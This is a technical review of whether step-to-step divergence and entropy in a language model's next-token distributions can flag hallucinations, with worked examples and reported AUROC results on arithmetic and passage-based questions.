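# Shifts between successive next-token distributions as a signal of factual error in language models

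## Next-token distributions and the case for reading errors from them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so researchers have looked for signs of error in the probabilities. One proposed sign is a sharp change in the distribution from one step to the next. Most direct tests of this sign concern reasoning mistakes in small models, so it is still unclear how well it identifies false claims about the world.

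### How a model writes

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". From this context the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and the probabilities come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

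The software then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities and would produce "Sydney" about one time in nine. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the model emits a stop token or reaches a length limit.

Each distribution is for a different position in the text. The candidates after "is" are cities, while those after "Canberra" are mostly punctuation marks. Some change from step to step is therefore normal in any text.

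Two numbers describe what happens at a single step. The token log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to one token: −0.17 for "Canberra" in the toy example, −2.17 for "Sydney". Exponentiating recovers the probability, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.52 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be zero if one city had all the probability, and ln 3, or 1.10, if all three cities were equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats.

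Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities do so only for a short list of candidate tokens, so outsiders rarely see the full distribution. *HALT* (2026), a detector that treats log-probabilities as a time series, uses 20 per step. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, usually record 50 and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. A list of 20 caps the measurable entropy at ln 20, about 3.0 nats. *Certain but not Probable?* instead adds an "other" token to hold the missing probability, with the caveat that the resulting entropy is probably a slight underestimate.

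### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each answer, or each token, a suspicion score. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

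AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, but an alarm does. The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the detector flags. A detector that flags 3 of 200 correct answers has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can be usable if the rate is per text, but not if it is per token. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, works with texts of about 120 tokens, and a detector can misfire on any of them. To hold false alarms to one clean text in 100, it can misfire on only about one token in 10,000. At a 1% rate per token, roughly 70% of clean texts would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99^120, treating tokens as independent).

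### Three kinds of mistake

"Hallucination" is the literature's word for what these detectors are meant to catch, and it covers at least three different things.

- **Factual error:** a statement that is false of the world, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney."
- **Reasoning error:** a faulty step on the way to an answer, such as adding two quantities where the problem calls for multiplying them.
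- **Faithfulness error:** a claim that a supplied document does not support, whether or not the claim is true.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the Olympics to distinguish truth from faithfulness to what a model was trained on or given. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 that answer is false, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. If a model is instead given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asked where the document says they took place, they count the answer "Paris" as a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the document, even though it is true.

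These schemes differ in how they classify reasoning errors. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, uses the category "procedural hallucination" for answers that the model reached through flawed reasoning even though every statement in them is true. *HAD* (2025) files flawed reasoning under faithfulness. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlap between schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out their categories.

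The experiments also mix factual errors with other kinds. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduces hallucinations as factually incorrect output. Its eight test sets include TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which ask for facts, but also GSM8K and SVAMP, which are arithmetic word problems, and SQuAD and CoQA, which ask about a supplied passage. The method can run on all eight because an outside judge defines what counts as a hallucination, but an average over them does not show which kind of mistake the score detects.

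There is some evidence that how well an uncertainty score detects errors depends on the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranked 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three small open models. For the same model, the rankings on different tasks were barely related. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. Every family of scores beat chance on short factual questions, but most were much closer to chance (0.5) on RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked claims that a source document does not support. Length could explain part of this gap, since the reference answers to the factual questions average about 6 tokens and the RAGTruth responses about 194. Even so, a good result on arithmetic is weak evidence that a score will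 detect factual errors.

### The argument in three premises

The case for reading factual errors from shifts in the distribution goes like this:

1. A model that lacks a fact spreads its probability over many tokens, or wavers between rival continuations.
2. The wavering shows as a sharp change between successive next-token distributions.
3. A threshold can separate such changes from those of ordinary writing.

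Flagged text is therefore more likely to be false than unflagged text. There can still be false alarms, as well as confident errors, where a model puts high probability on a falsehood.

When a model knows little about a subject, its next-token distribution tends to spread out. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) illustrates this with two prompts. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many mentions of the name puts most of its probability on words like "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the distribution is flatter because nothing in training singles out a profession, and the word the model generates is likely to be untrue of the John Smith in question. Villani and colleagues make the more general point that strong support from the training data concentrates probability on a few plausible tokens, and that entropy rises as that support weakens.

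Entropy is only loosely linked to hallucination. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), which deals with text generated from an input, splits the entropy of a step into a sum over the tokens that suit the input and a sum over those that do not. For the chance of an unsuitable word to be near zero, the second sum must be near zero. But the total can still be high because several words would suit, such as "town", "city" and "place", so the paper finds no monotonic relationship between entropy and hallucination. It treats the connection as a question for experiment. Five years later, Agnimo and colleagues complain that people often take the connection for granted.

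For the step from wavering to a sharp change, the fullest argument comes from Chen and colleagues, and it concerns reasoning. They describe generation as a feedback loop. The model has an internal state h_t, which determines the distribution p_t; the software picks a token from p_t; and the token helps determine the next state, h_(t+1). Someone outside sees only the distributions. An abrupt shift in them is, on this view, the visible trace of an abrupt change within. To back this up they derive an inequality for the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions:

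JSD(p_t, p_(t−1)) ≥ (κ² σ² / 8) · ‖h_t − h_(t−1)‖²

Here σ is the least the logits move per unit of change in the internal state, and κ reflects how strongly the probabilities respond when the logits move. If neither is tiny, a big internal change must produce a visible shift. An alarm would have to work in reverse, inferring a big internal change from a visible shift. The inequality does not justify that inference, because a small internal change could also produce a large shift. The guarantee also fails when the model is almost certain of its next token, because κ then approaches zero.

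Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the assumption behind σ strong and local, use none of the bounds to set thresholds, and claim only that large shifts are "consistent with" substantial internal changes. They also state that their signal is not a hallucination detector, so others would have to justify taking it as evidence of factual error. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers related support, again for reasoning, by finding that entropy jumps relative to neighbouring segments where a chain of reasoning first goes wrong.

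The distributions after "is" and after "Canberra" differ greatly even in a true sentence, so a detector needs a baseline for how much change is normal. Villani and colleagues offer a template, although they apply it to entropy rather than step-to-step change. They pool the entropies of all the tokens in answers that a judge has passed as good, and record what share of those tokens falls at or below any given value. A new answer gets two such shares, one for its mean entropy and one for its maximum, and its score is their geometric mean. For example, an answer whose mean sits at the 70th percentile of good tokens and whose maximum sits at the 99th scores √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83. They classify an answer as a hallucination if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Their proof that false alarms become rare in long answers assumes that the entropies in a good answer are independent draws from one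 distribution, which they concede is not strictly true.

Each premise is an empirical claim, and later sections test all three.

### Why the idea appeals

If the argument held up, the resulting detector would need very little computation. Chen and colleagues compute their signal from a single generation, and the computation grows with the number of steps times the number of candidates logged at each step. A 128-token answer with 50 candidates per step gives 6,400 probabilities, and processing them takes a negligible amount of computation compared with running the model. Rival methods that compare several answers must generate those answers first. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy, which measures spread over the meanings of sampled answers, always needs more than one answer. Villani and colleagues say consistency methods need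 five or more.

The detector also needs no reference text. Fact-checking against an external database requires a database that covers the question and a way to search it, whereas the model already produces the probabilities as it writes the answer. However, the detector needs access to those probabilities. *SelfCheckGPT* compared sampled answers instead, partly because systems such as ChatGPT might not disclose their output probabilities.

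This approach also doesn't require training a classifier. Chen and colleagues use a fixed formula with no fitted weights. Setting an alarm threshold still requires data, and the method of Villani and colleagues normally needs answers that someone has already judged. Without labels, they pool all the answers and accept some contamination. If 5% of the pooled answers are hallucinated, the reference curve can be off by up to five percentage points, on top of sampling error.

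A final advantage of comparing each next-token distribution with the one before it is that the comparison needs only the current and previous steps, so in principle it can flag an error before the sentence is finished. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes detection during generation from detection afterwards, which matters in practice for a chatbot that streams its words to a reader. Itkin argues that a monitor that runs during generation should be judged by how many tokens appear between the start of the made-up material and the alarm. If the alarm comes ten tokens late, the reader has already seen the claim. Not all methods that need little compute can raise an alarm this early. Villani and colleagues describe theirs as suitable for real-time use, but its score uses the mean and maximum entropy of the whole answer,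 so as they define it, it can't be computed until the answer is complete.

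## Measuring the divergence between successive steps

To detect a sharp change between two next-token distributions, a detector must measure how much they differ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the basic measure, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is a variant that works better with the short candidate lists that commercial interfaces return.

### From KL divergence to JSD

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens, the KL divergence is

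KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under P. The total is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) describes KL as the extra information, in nats, that someone needs on average to interpret outcomes drawn from P as if they came from Q.

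KL divergence is asymmetric. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.37 but KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.51. The definition in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) requires Q to be nonzero for every token that has nonzero probability under P. If Q is zero for even one such token, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite.

JSD avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

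M = ½(P + Q)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

JSD is symmetric, so swapping P and Q does not change it, and it is always finite. M(v) is at least half of P(v), so the ratio P(v)/M(v) never exceeds 2 and its logarithm never exceeds ln 2. JSD therefore ranges from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) for distributions with no tokens in common. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives three reasons to prefer JSD to KL: it is symmetric, bounded, and numerically stable when two distributions barely overlap.

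Step-to-step divergence is the JSD between the next-token distribution at one step and the distribution at the step before:

D_t = JSD(p_t, p_(t−1))

Chen and colleagues add the entropy at the same step, H_t, to get their instability signal, I_t = D_t + H_t. They weight the two terms equally throughout and do not tune the weights.

### Computing it from the top candidates

Usually the detector has only the k most probable tokens at each step, with their log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues compute D_t from these lists as follows:

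1. Exponentiate the k log-probabilities at each step to recover the probabilities.
2. Divide each one by the sum of its list, so that each list adds up to 1.
3. Take the union of the two lists. With k = 50, it has between 50 and 100 tokens.
4. Give a probability of zero to any token that is missing from one of the lists.
5. Average the two lists to get M, and apply the JSD formula, skipping any term whose own probability is zero.

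KL would fail at step 4, because a token that drops off the list gets a probability of zero, and a single such zero makes KL infinite. KL between two complete distributions is finite in principle, since the softmax function never produces an exact zero. A common fix is to replace the zeros with a tiny constant, but the result then depends on the constant. For a step with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 followed by a list with no shared tokens, KL is about 13.7 nats with a constant of 10⁻⁶ and 27.5 with 10⁻¹². Chen and colleagues tried adding 10⁻¹² inside the logarithms of their JSD and found that it did not change their results.

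JSD is always finite on short lists, but it can be misleading. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at one step and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at the next. Over the whole vocabulary the JSD is 0.11, a mild shift. An interface that returned only the top two tokens would give the first two at one step and the last two at the next. Those lists have no tokens in common, so the JSD would rise to its maximum of 0.69. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that truncation can amplify spikes in this way.

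They also tested how the number of candidates kept per step affects the prediction of reasoning errors. On 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the peak instability signal had an AUROC of 0.657 with 50 candidates, 0.635 with 20 and 0.626 with 10. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, with six models, going from 20 candidates to 100 changed the AUROC by at most 0.012. Lists of 20 or more therefore seem adequate for that signal. But the signal includes entropy, so JSD alone may be more affected by truncation.

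### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "is" a probability of 0.97 and a comma 0.03 after "The capital of Australia", and it writes "is". At the next step, the model could be unsure which city to name, confident and right, or confident and wrong.

| Next step | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | JSD from previous step | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
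| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

For the unsure version, the union of the lists contains "is", the comma and the three cities. Each token appears in only one list, so its average probability is half its probability in that list (for example, 0.485 for "is" and 0.30 for Canberra). Every ratio in the formula is therefore 2, and its logarithm is ln 2. The weights in each list add up to 1, so both KL terms and the JSD equal ln 2. The other two versions give the same result because it does not depend on how the probability is divided among the cities.

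Entropy does depend on that division, and it identifies the unsure version. It accounts for the whole gap between 1.52 and 0.83 in the instability signal. Neither measure can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, because both formulas use only the sizes of the probabilities and whether a token appears in both lists. Swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" therefore leaves every figure the same.

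JSD gives graded values only when the two steps share candidates. This can happen inside a number, if the model writes numbers one digit at a time. Say it is writing 72. At the first step it gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1, and at the next step it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each digit, and the JSD is

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

This is a little over half the maximum, although the model's first choice has completely reversed. A step from a verb to the name of a city scores nearly twice as high. The reversal does not indicate an error, because the model wrote the first digit of 72 and then the second.

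### Successive steps predict different positions

A large D_t does not mean that the model has revised an earlier prediction, because p_(t−1) and p_t are predictions for different positions. Here, p_(t−1) predicts the word after "Australia", and p_t predicts the word after "is". Grammar alone will produce large shifts, because nouns and verbs tend to follow different words, and few words can appear twice in a row.

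Grammar can force a large shift between successive distributions. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.97, writes it, and then gives it zero because the word cannot be repeated. The JSD must then be at least 0.62, whatever happens to the other tokens. If the model had given the same token only 0.5, the minimum would be 0.22. A confident choice of an ordinary word therefore guarantees a larger minimum shift at the next step than a hesitant choice, which is awkward for a detector that treats shifts as signs of uncertainty.

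Data from Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this turnover. They pooled 900 runs of the one-billion-parameter Llama model on arithmetic problems and compared the ten most probable tokens at the step where the instability signal peaked with the ten at the step before. They defined turnover as one minus the fraction of distinct tokens across the two lists that appear in both. It averaged 0.82 in runs with correct final answers and 0.84 in runs with wrong ones, or about three shared tokens out of ten in both cases. Ordinary steps may overlap more, because the peak step was selected for its high instability.

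Still, a hundred-token answer has many chances for at least one almost complete turnover. If most answers contain one, the largest JSD in each will be close to ln 2 whether the answer is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the largest JSD was nearly constant across answers from this model. The next section covers how poorly it predicted wrong answers. They suggest that truncated lists are the cause. Truncation probably contributes, but using the full vocabulary might not help much. In the Australia example, if "is" kept a probability of 0.001 at the second step instead of zero, the JSD would only fall from 0.693 to 0.689.

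The inequality in the previous section does not avoid this problem, because the internal state has to change between steps for the model to predict the next position.

### Successive steps on a fixed question

Researchers who study human reading also want to know how much each new word changes a person's expectations. They often avoid the problem by measuring expectations about the whole sentence. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* reports Roger Levy's result that the KL divergence between the distributions over possible utterances before and after a word equals the word's surprisal, which is the negative natural log of its probability given the preceding context.

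The reason is easy to see with the same example. Before "is" arrives, there is some distribution over all the complete sentences that could start with "The capital of Australia". The arrival of "is" eliminates the sentences that continue differently, which together had a probability of 0.03. The remaining ones all scale up by the same factor, 1/0.97. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the average logarithm of that factor:

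KL(after ‖ before) = ln(1 / 0.97) ≈ 0.03

The direction of the KL divergence matters here because KL(before ‖ after) would be infinite. JSD is finite in both directions, and it is about 0.01 for these two distributions over sentences, compared with 0.69 for the next-token distributions at the same two moments. So adding "is" barely changes what the sentence is likely to be, even though it completely changes the candidates for the next word.

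This suggests that a detector could track changes of expectation by holding the question fixed. But if the question is which sentence the model will write, the KL divergence equals the token's negative log-probability, so a detector that already has log-probabilities gains nothing from it. A narrower question can give a different measure. *A Rational Model of Incremental Argument Interpretation*, which studies Swedish transitive clauses, uses a distribution over the possible parses, or grammatical analyses, of a single sentence. Each new piece of input turns a prior distribution into a posterior one, and the KL divergence between them is called Bayesian surprise. An improbable word that leaves the likely parse unchanged would have high surprisal but low Bayesian surprise.

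*Bayesian Surprise Predicts Human Event Segmentation in Story Listening* (2023) used GPT-2 to compute a distribution over the next word at every point in three stories, while human listeners marked where one event ended and another began. Bayesian surprise rose briefly at these boundaries, but surprisal did not reliably do so. The experiment did not study errors, but it suggests that a shift in a model's predictions can accompany a change of scene, so scene changes, like grammar, could cause false alarms in an error detector.

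Diffusion language models make it possible to compare successive steps at a single position in the text. They start with masked positions and fill them in over many iterations instead of writing from left to right, and each iteration produces a new distribution for each position. *Focus on the Core* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes the JSD between a position's distributions at consecutive iterations. Here both distributions predict the same word, so a large JSD does mean that the model has revised its prediction.

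Even then, they do not read a revision as an error. They take it as a sign that the token carries a lot of information, as numbers and names do in mathematics problems, and they use these tokens to guide the model's later predictions. They also found a single comparison too noisy to rely on, because a distribution fluctuates as the model fills in the surrounding positions. They therefore keep a running average for each position:

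S_t = α S_(t−1) + (1 − α) D_t

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past iterations carry. Their tests concern mathematics, code and logical reasoning, and measure whether the final output improves rather than whether the shifts predict mistakes.

Their formula also differs from that of Chen and colleagues by summing over only the top candidates at the current iteration, instead of the union of both lists. If the two distributions share no tokens, the sum omits half of the JSD and gives about 0.35 instead of 0.69. Although both versions are called JSD, a threshold set for one would therefore be wrong for the other.

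*Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) uses KL divergence instead, again at a fixed position, but for the opposite purpose of finding tokens that have settled. It assumes that the change in a position's logits at the next iteration is at most a constant times the square root of the latest KL divergence. If the divergence is small, the logits should change little further, so the software can stop recomputing that token.

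### Divergences that compare other things

Many papers on hallucination report a KL divergence or a JSD that does not compare successive steps. Results for one kind of comparison are weak evidence about another, so it helps to state what each comparison holds fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Successive steps | The model, and the text apart from one added token | The position to predict |
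| Layers of the network | The text and the position | The depth at which the prediction is taken |
| Different wordings | The model and the meaning of the question | The phrasing of the prompt |
| Two models | The text and the position | The model |
| Next-token distribution and uniform | A reference with equal probability for every token | How concentrated the prediction is |
| Attention weights and uniform | A reference with equal weight on every earlier token | How concentrated the attention is |

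A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an intermediate layer can yield a provisional next-token distribution. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2024) compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the final layer's distribution and those of several earlier layers, and keep the largest value. They follow DoLa, a decoding method whose developers observed that the divergence stays high even in the upper layers when a token requires factual knowledge. Niu and colleagues study factual errors on medical questions. They treat the layer divergence, the entropy and the highest probability as separate criteria, and look for tokens with outlying values on each. All three are measured at a single position, so the comparison does not involve the change of grammatical role from one word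 to the next.

Another approach is to ask the same question in two different wordings. In *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) have the model reword a query while keeping its meaning, then compute the JSD between the internal distributions for the two versions at each layer. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, they treat the model's knowledge as unreliable and retrieve outside documents. They too prefer JSD to KL because it is symmetric and bounded. Step-to-step divergence is supposed to detect a similar instability, but comparing two wordings is much cleaner because a model with reliable knowledge of the answer should respond to both in the same way, while it should still predict different words at successive steps.

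*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* also varies the prompt, although it does not look for errors. It compares the distributions for the first token of a response when the prompt does and does not reveal something about the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases it examines, 20 tokens out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the JSD. These tokens were the beginnings of words associated with the identity rather than generic function words, so most of the divergence at this fixed position came from content in those cases.

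Comparing two models at the same point in the same text has a further advantage. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning alters a model's predictions, relies on a property called the chain rule. If P and Q are the distributions over whole texts that the two models produce, with next-token distributions p_t and q_t, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t E[ KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ]

where the average E is over the earlier tokens as the first model would write them. The divergences at individual steps therefore add up to the divergence between the models' complete outputs. Step-to-step divergences do not add up to anything of this kind, because they compare one model with itself at different positions.

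Divergence from a uniform distribution is entropy in another form. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the formula reduces to

KL(p_t ‖ uniform) = ln V − H(p_t)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the unsure version of the Australia example scores 10.7 and both confident versions score 11.4. This is the reverse of their ranking by entropy. In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from this quantity but object that very different distributions can have the same entropy. They instead compute the JSD between each token's distribution and the average distribution over the sequence, and use it to choose which tokens to train on in reasoning tasks, not to detect errors.

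The two confident versions in the Australia example illustrate the objection. They have identical entropies, but the JSD between them is 0.56. Computing that figure requires both a correct run and a false one, whereas in ordinary use a detector has only one run and no way to determine whether it is correct. A later section discusses this comparison and spilled energy, another measure that links neighbouring steps.

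Van Dijk's method also measures distance from uniform, but for distributions over positions in the context instead of tokens in the vocabulary. At each step, every attention head assigns a weight to each token so far, which determines how much that token contributes to the head's output. For T tokens, the divergence from equal weights is ln T − H, where H is the entropy of the weights. A head that puts all its weight on one token scores ln T, or about 4.6 when T is 100, and a head that spreads its weight evenly scores zero. Van Dijk averages each head's score over the tokens of the answer, then trains a small classifier on these averages to predict whether the answer is correct. The method requires access to the model's internals, because the weights can't be recovered from the log-probabilities that a commercial interface returns.

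## Does a large shift predict a wrong answer?

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether sharp shifts between successive next-token distributions accompany wrong answers. Their instability signal, which adds entropy to the shift, predicts wrong answers moderately well on arithmetic problems and usually a little less well on questions about supplied passages. The shift alone barely predicted wrong answers. They present the signal as a diagnostic for reasoning, not as a hallucination detector, and they didn't test it on questions that require a model to recall facts without help.

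### Results on arithmetic and supplied passages

The score for a whole answer is the highest value that the instability signal, I_t, reaches at any step:

S = max_t I_t

One turbulent step is therefore enough to give a long answer a high score, however steady the rest of it is.

Chen and colleagues tested six open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on two full datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 school arithmetic test problems, so its errors are reasoning errors. HotpotQA has 7,405 validation questions that require a model to combine information from several Wikipedia passages. The version they used mixes the relevant passages with irrelevant ones. A wrong answer on HotpotQA can be factually false, but the usual cause is probably that the model misread the passages or combined them badly.

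| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 0.673 | 48.3% | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 0.687 | 63.2% | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 0.692 | 70.4% | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.1% | 0.714 | 41.0% | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.6% | 0.643 | 53.7% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 0.644 | 67.5% | 0.654 |

Every AUROC is above chance (0.5). An AUROC of 0.69 means that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one in about seven pairings out of ten, which is useful for ranking answers, but the scores of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. The smallest Qwen model has the highest AUROC on arithmetic and the lowest on HotpotQA, so a high AUROC on one kind of error does not imply a high AUROC on the other.

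Length is an obvious confounder, because a maximum tends to rise with the number of steps it covers and harder problems may lead to longer answers. Chen and colleagues recomputed the score from the first 50 steps only. On 300 GSM8K problems, the AUROC of the one-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed (0.657 to 0.664), and they conclude that the signal is not an artefact of length. On the full test set, however, the restriction lowered every model's AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09, to between 0.565 and 0.654, so some of the predictive power comes from later steps or from the number of steps itself. On HotpotQA the restriction made almost no difference, presumably because the answers rarely exceed 50 tokens.

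### Entropy does nearly all the work

Chen and colleagues also scored those 300 arithmetic answers with each part of the signal separately. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| Score | Whole answer | First 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of JSD and entropy | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Highest entropy | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Largest change in entropy between steps | 0.563 | 0.544 |
| Highest JSD | 0.511 | 0.418 |

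Entropy alone gets almost the same result as the full signal. The model answered 37 of the 300 problems correctly, which gives 9,731 pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer. Adding JSD to entropy improves the AUROC by 0.007, equivalent to ranking about 68 more of those pairs correctly.

One reason is that entropy has a much wider range than JSD. With 50 candidates per step, entropy can reach ln 50, or 3.9 nats, while JSD cannot exceed 0.69. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes entropy as near zero at most steps of a run, with sharp spikes at a few. The highest sum of the two will usually fall on one of those spikes. If JSD is already close to its maximum there, adding it raises every answer's score by about the same amount. That would change AUROC little, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank.

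Chen and colleagues put each answer's next-token distributions in random order and recomputed the signal. Shuffling leaves every entropy unchanged, but it replaces each comparison of neighbouring steps with a comparison of two arbitrary ones. The AUROC fell only from 0.657 to 0.652, which also suggests that shifts between true neighbours carry little information about errors.

Shuffling the distributions had more effect within the first 50 steps, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.664 to 0.641. Chen and colleagues also tried computing each JSD from distributions that were truly adjacent and then shuffling the resulting values. The AUROC was lower still, at 0.617, so the loss of true neighbours probably did not cause the first drop. Both shuffles move later steps into the 50-step window and early ones out, so the test mostly shows that it matters which steps the window contains.

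JSD alone scored 0.418, which means that right answers tended to contain larger shifts than wrong ones in the first 50 steps. With only 37 right answers, this could easily be chance. It also fits the earlier point that confident word choices can produce larger shifts than uncertain ones.

Changes in entropy also did poorly, at 0.563. If high entropy came in isolated spikes, the largest change would nearly equal the highest entropy, and the two scores should perform alike. The gap in their performance suggests that wrong answers contain stretches where entropy stays high but changes only modestly from one step to the next. Consistent with this, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* reports that entropy stays higher in the invalid segments that follow the first error in a chain of reasoning.

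Chen and colleagues suggest that JSD alone fails because the candidate lists are truncated. A simpler explanation is that successive steps predict different positions in the text, as the previous section described.

JSD computed from the full vocabulary should separate right answers from wrong ones if truncation is the problem, but not if the change of position is. Chen and colleagues logged the full vocabulary for 100 answers, but they used those runs to study when the peak occurs. Until someone runs the comparison, the change-of-position explanation has the advantage that it would hold for any model and any list length.

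The shuffling test cannot show whether the order of the entropies matters, because shuffling does not change the highest value. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EDIS* that order matters, at least in mathematics. Their score counts how often entropy rises across a window of tokens and how often it rebounds above its lowest value so far. It averages the two counts and multiplies the result by one plus the variance of the entropy. They used the score to weight votes among 16 sampled solutions per problem, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics benchmarks. The weighted vote was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% when they weighted by average entropy.

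Changes in entropy may not have produced this gain. Most tokens have an entropy near zero, so the lowest value so far soon approaches zero, and from then on the rebound count is just the number of high-entropy tokens. This count also grows with the length of the solution. The gain is measured against average entropy, whereas the strong baseline in Chen and colleagues' experiment was maximum entropy.

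*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also used order, and found that GSM8K solutions whose entropy fell at every reasoning step had 2.5 times the odds of being right, while the total size of the fall did not predict correctness. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an independent, preregistered reproduction, confirmed the first finding on three standard instruction-tuned models, but the second held in only two of six tests. The reproduction suggests that the informative quantity is the final entropy, which is again a level rather than a change.

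### Early and late peaks

A model can still answer correctly after a burst of instability. Chen and colleagues call instability *corrective* when the model stabilizes afterwards and answers correctly, and *destructive* when it stays unstable and answers incorrectly. These definitions include the outcome, so they cannot be used to predict it. The paper therefore uses the position of the peak as a proxy, treating early peaks as corrective and late peaks as destructive.

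They tested this on 100 arithmetic answers from the one-billion-parameter Llama model, using the full vocabulary.

| Position of the peak | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the answer | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| Between a quarter and halfway | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Second half | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The trend is clear, but only 14 answers had late peaks. Two more correct answers in that group would have doubled its accuracy. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference in accuracy between early and late peaks, which is weak support because the cut-offs could have been drawn elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tried other cut-offs and found gaps of 23 to 41 percentage points, but the late group never had more than 19 answers.

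A second version of the test is more convincing. An answer that runs into trouble near its end has few tokens left to recover, so they also looked for the peak in only the first 50 steps of each answer. This split the answers more evenly. Of the 53 answers that peaked after step 25, 28% were correct, compared with about 49% of the other 47. For this model on this task, answers with late peaks seem less likely to be correct than answers with early ones.

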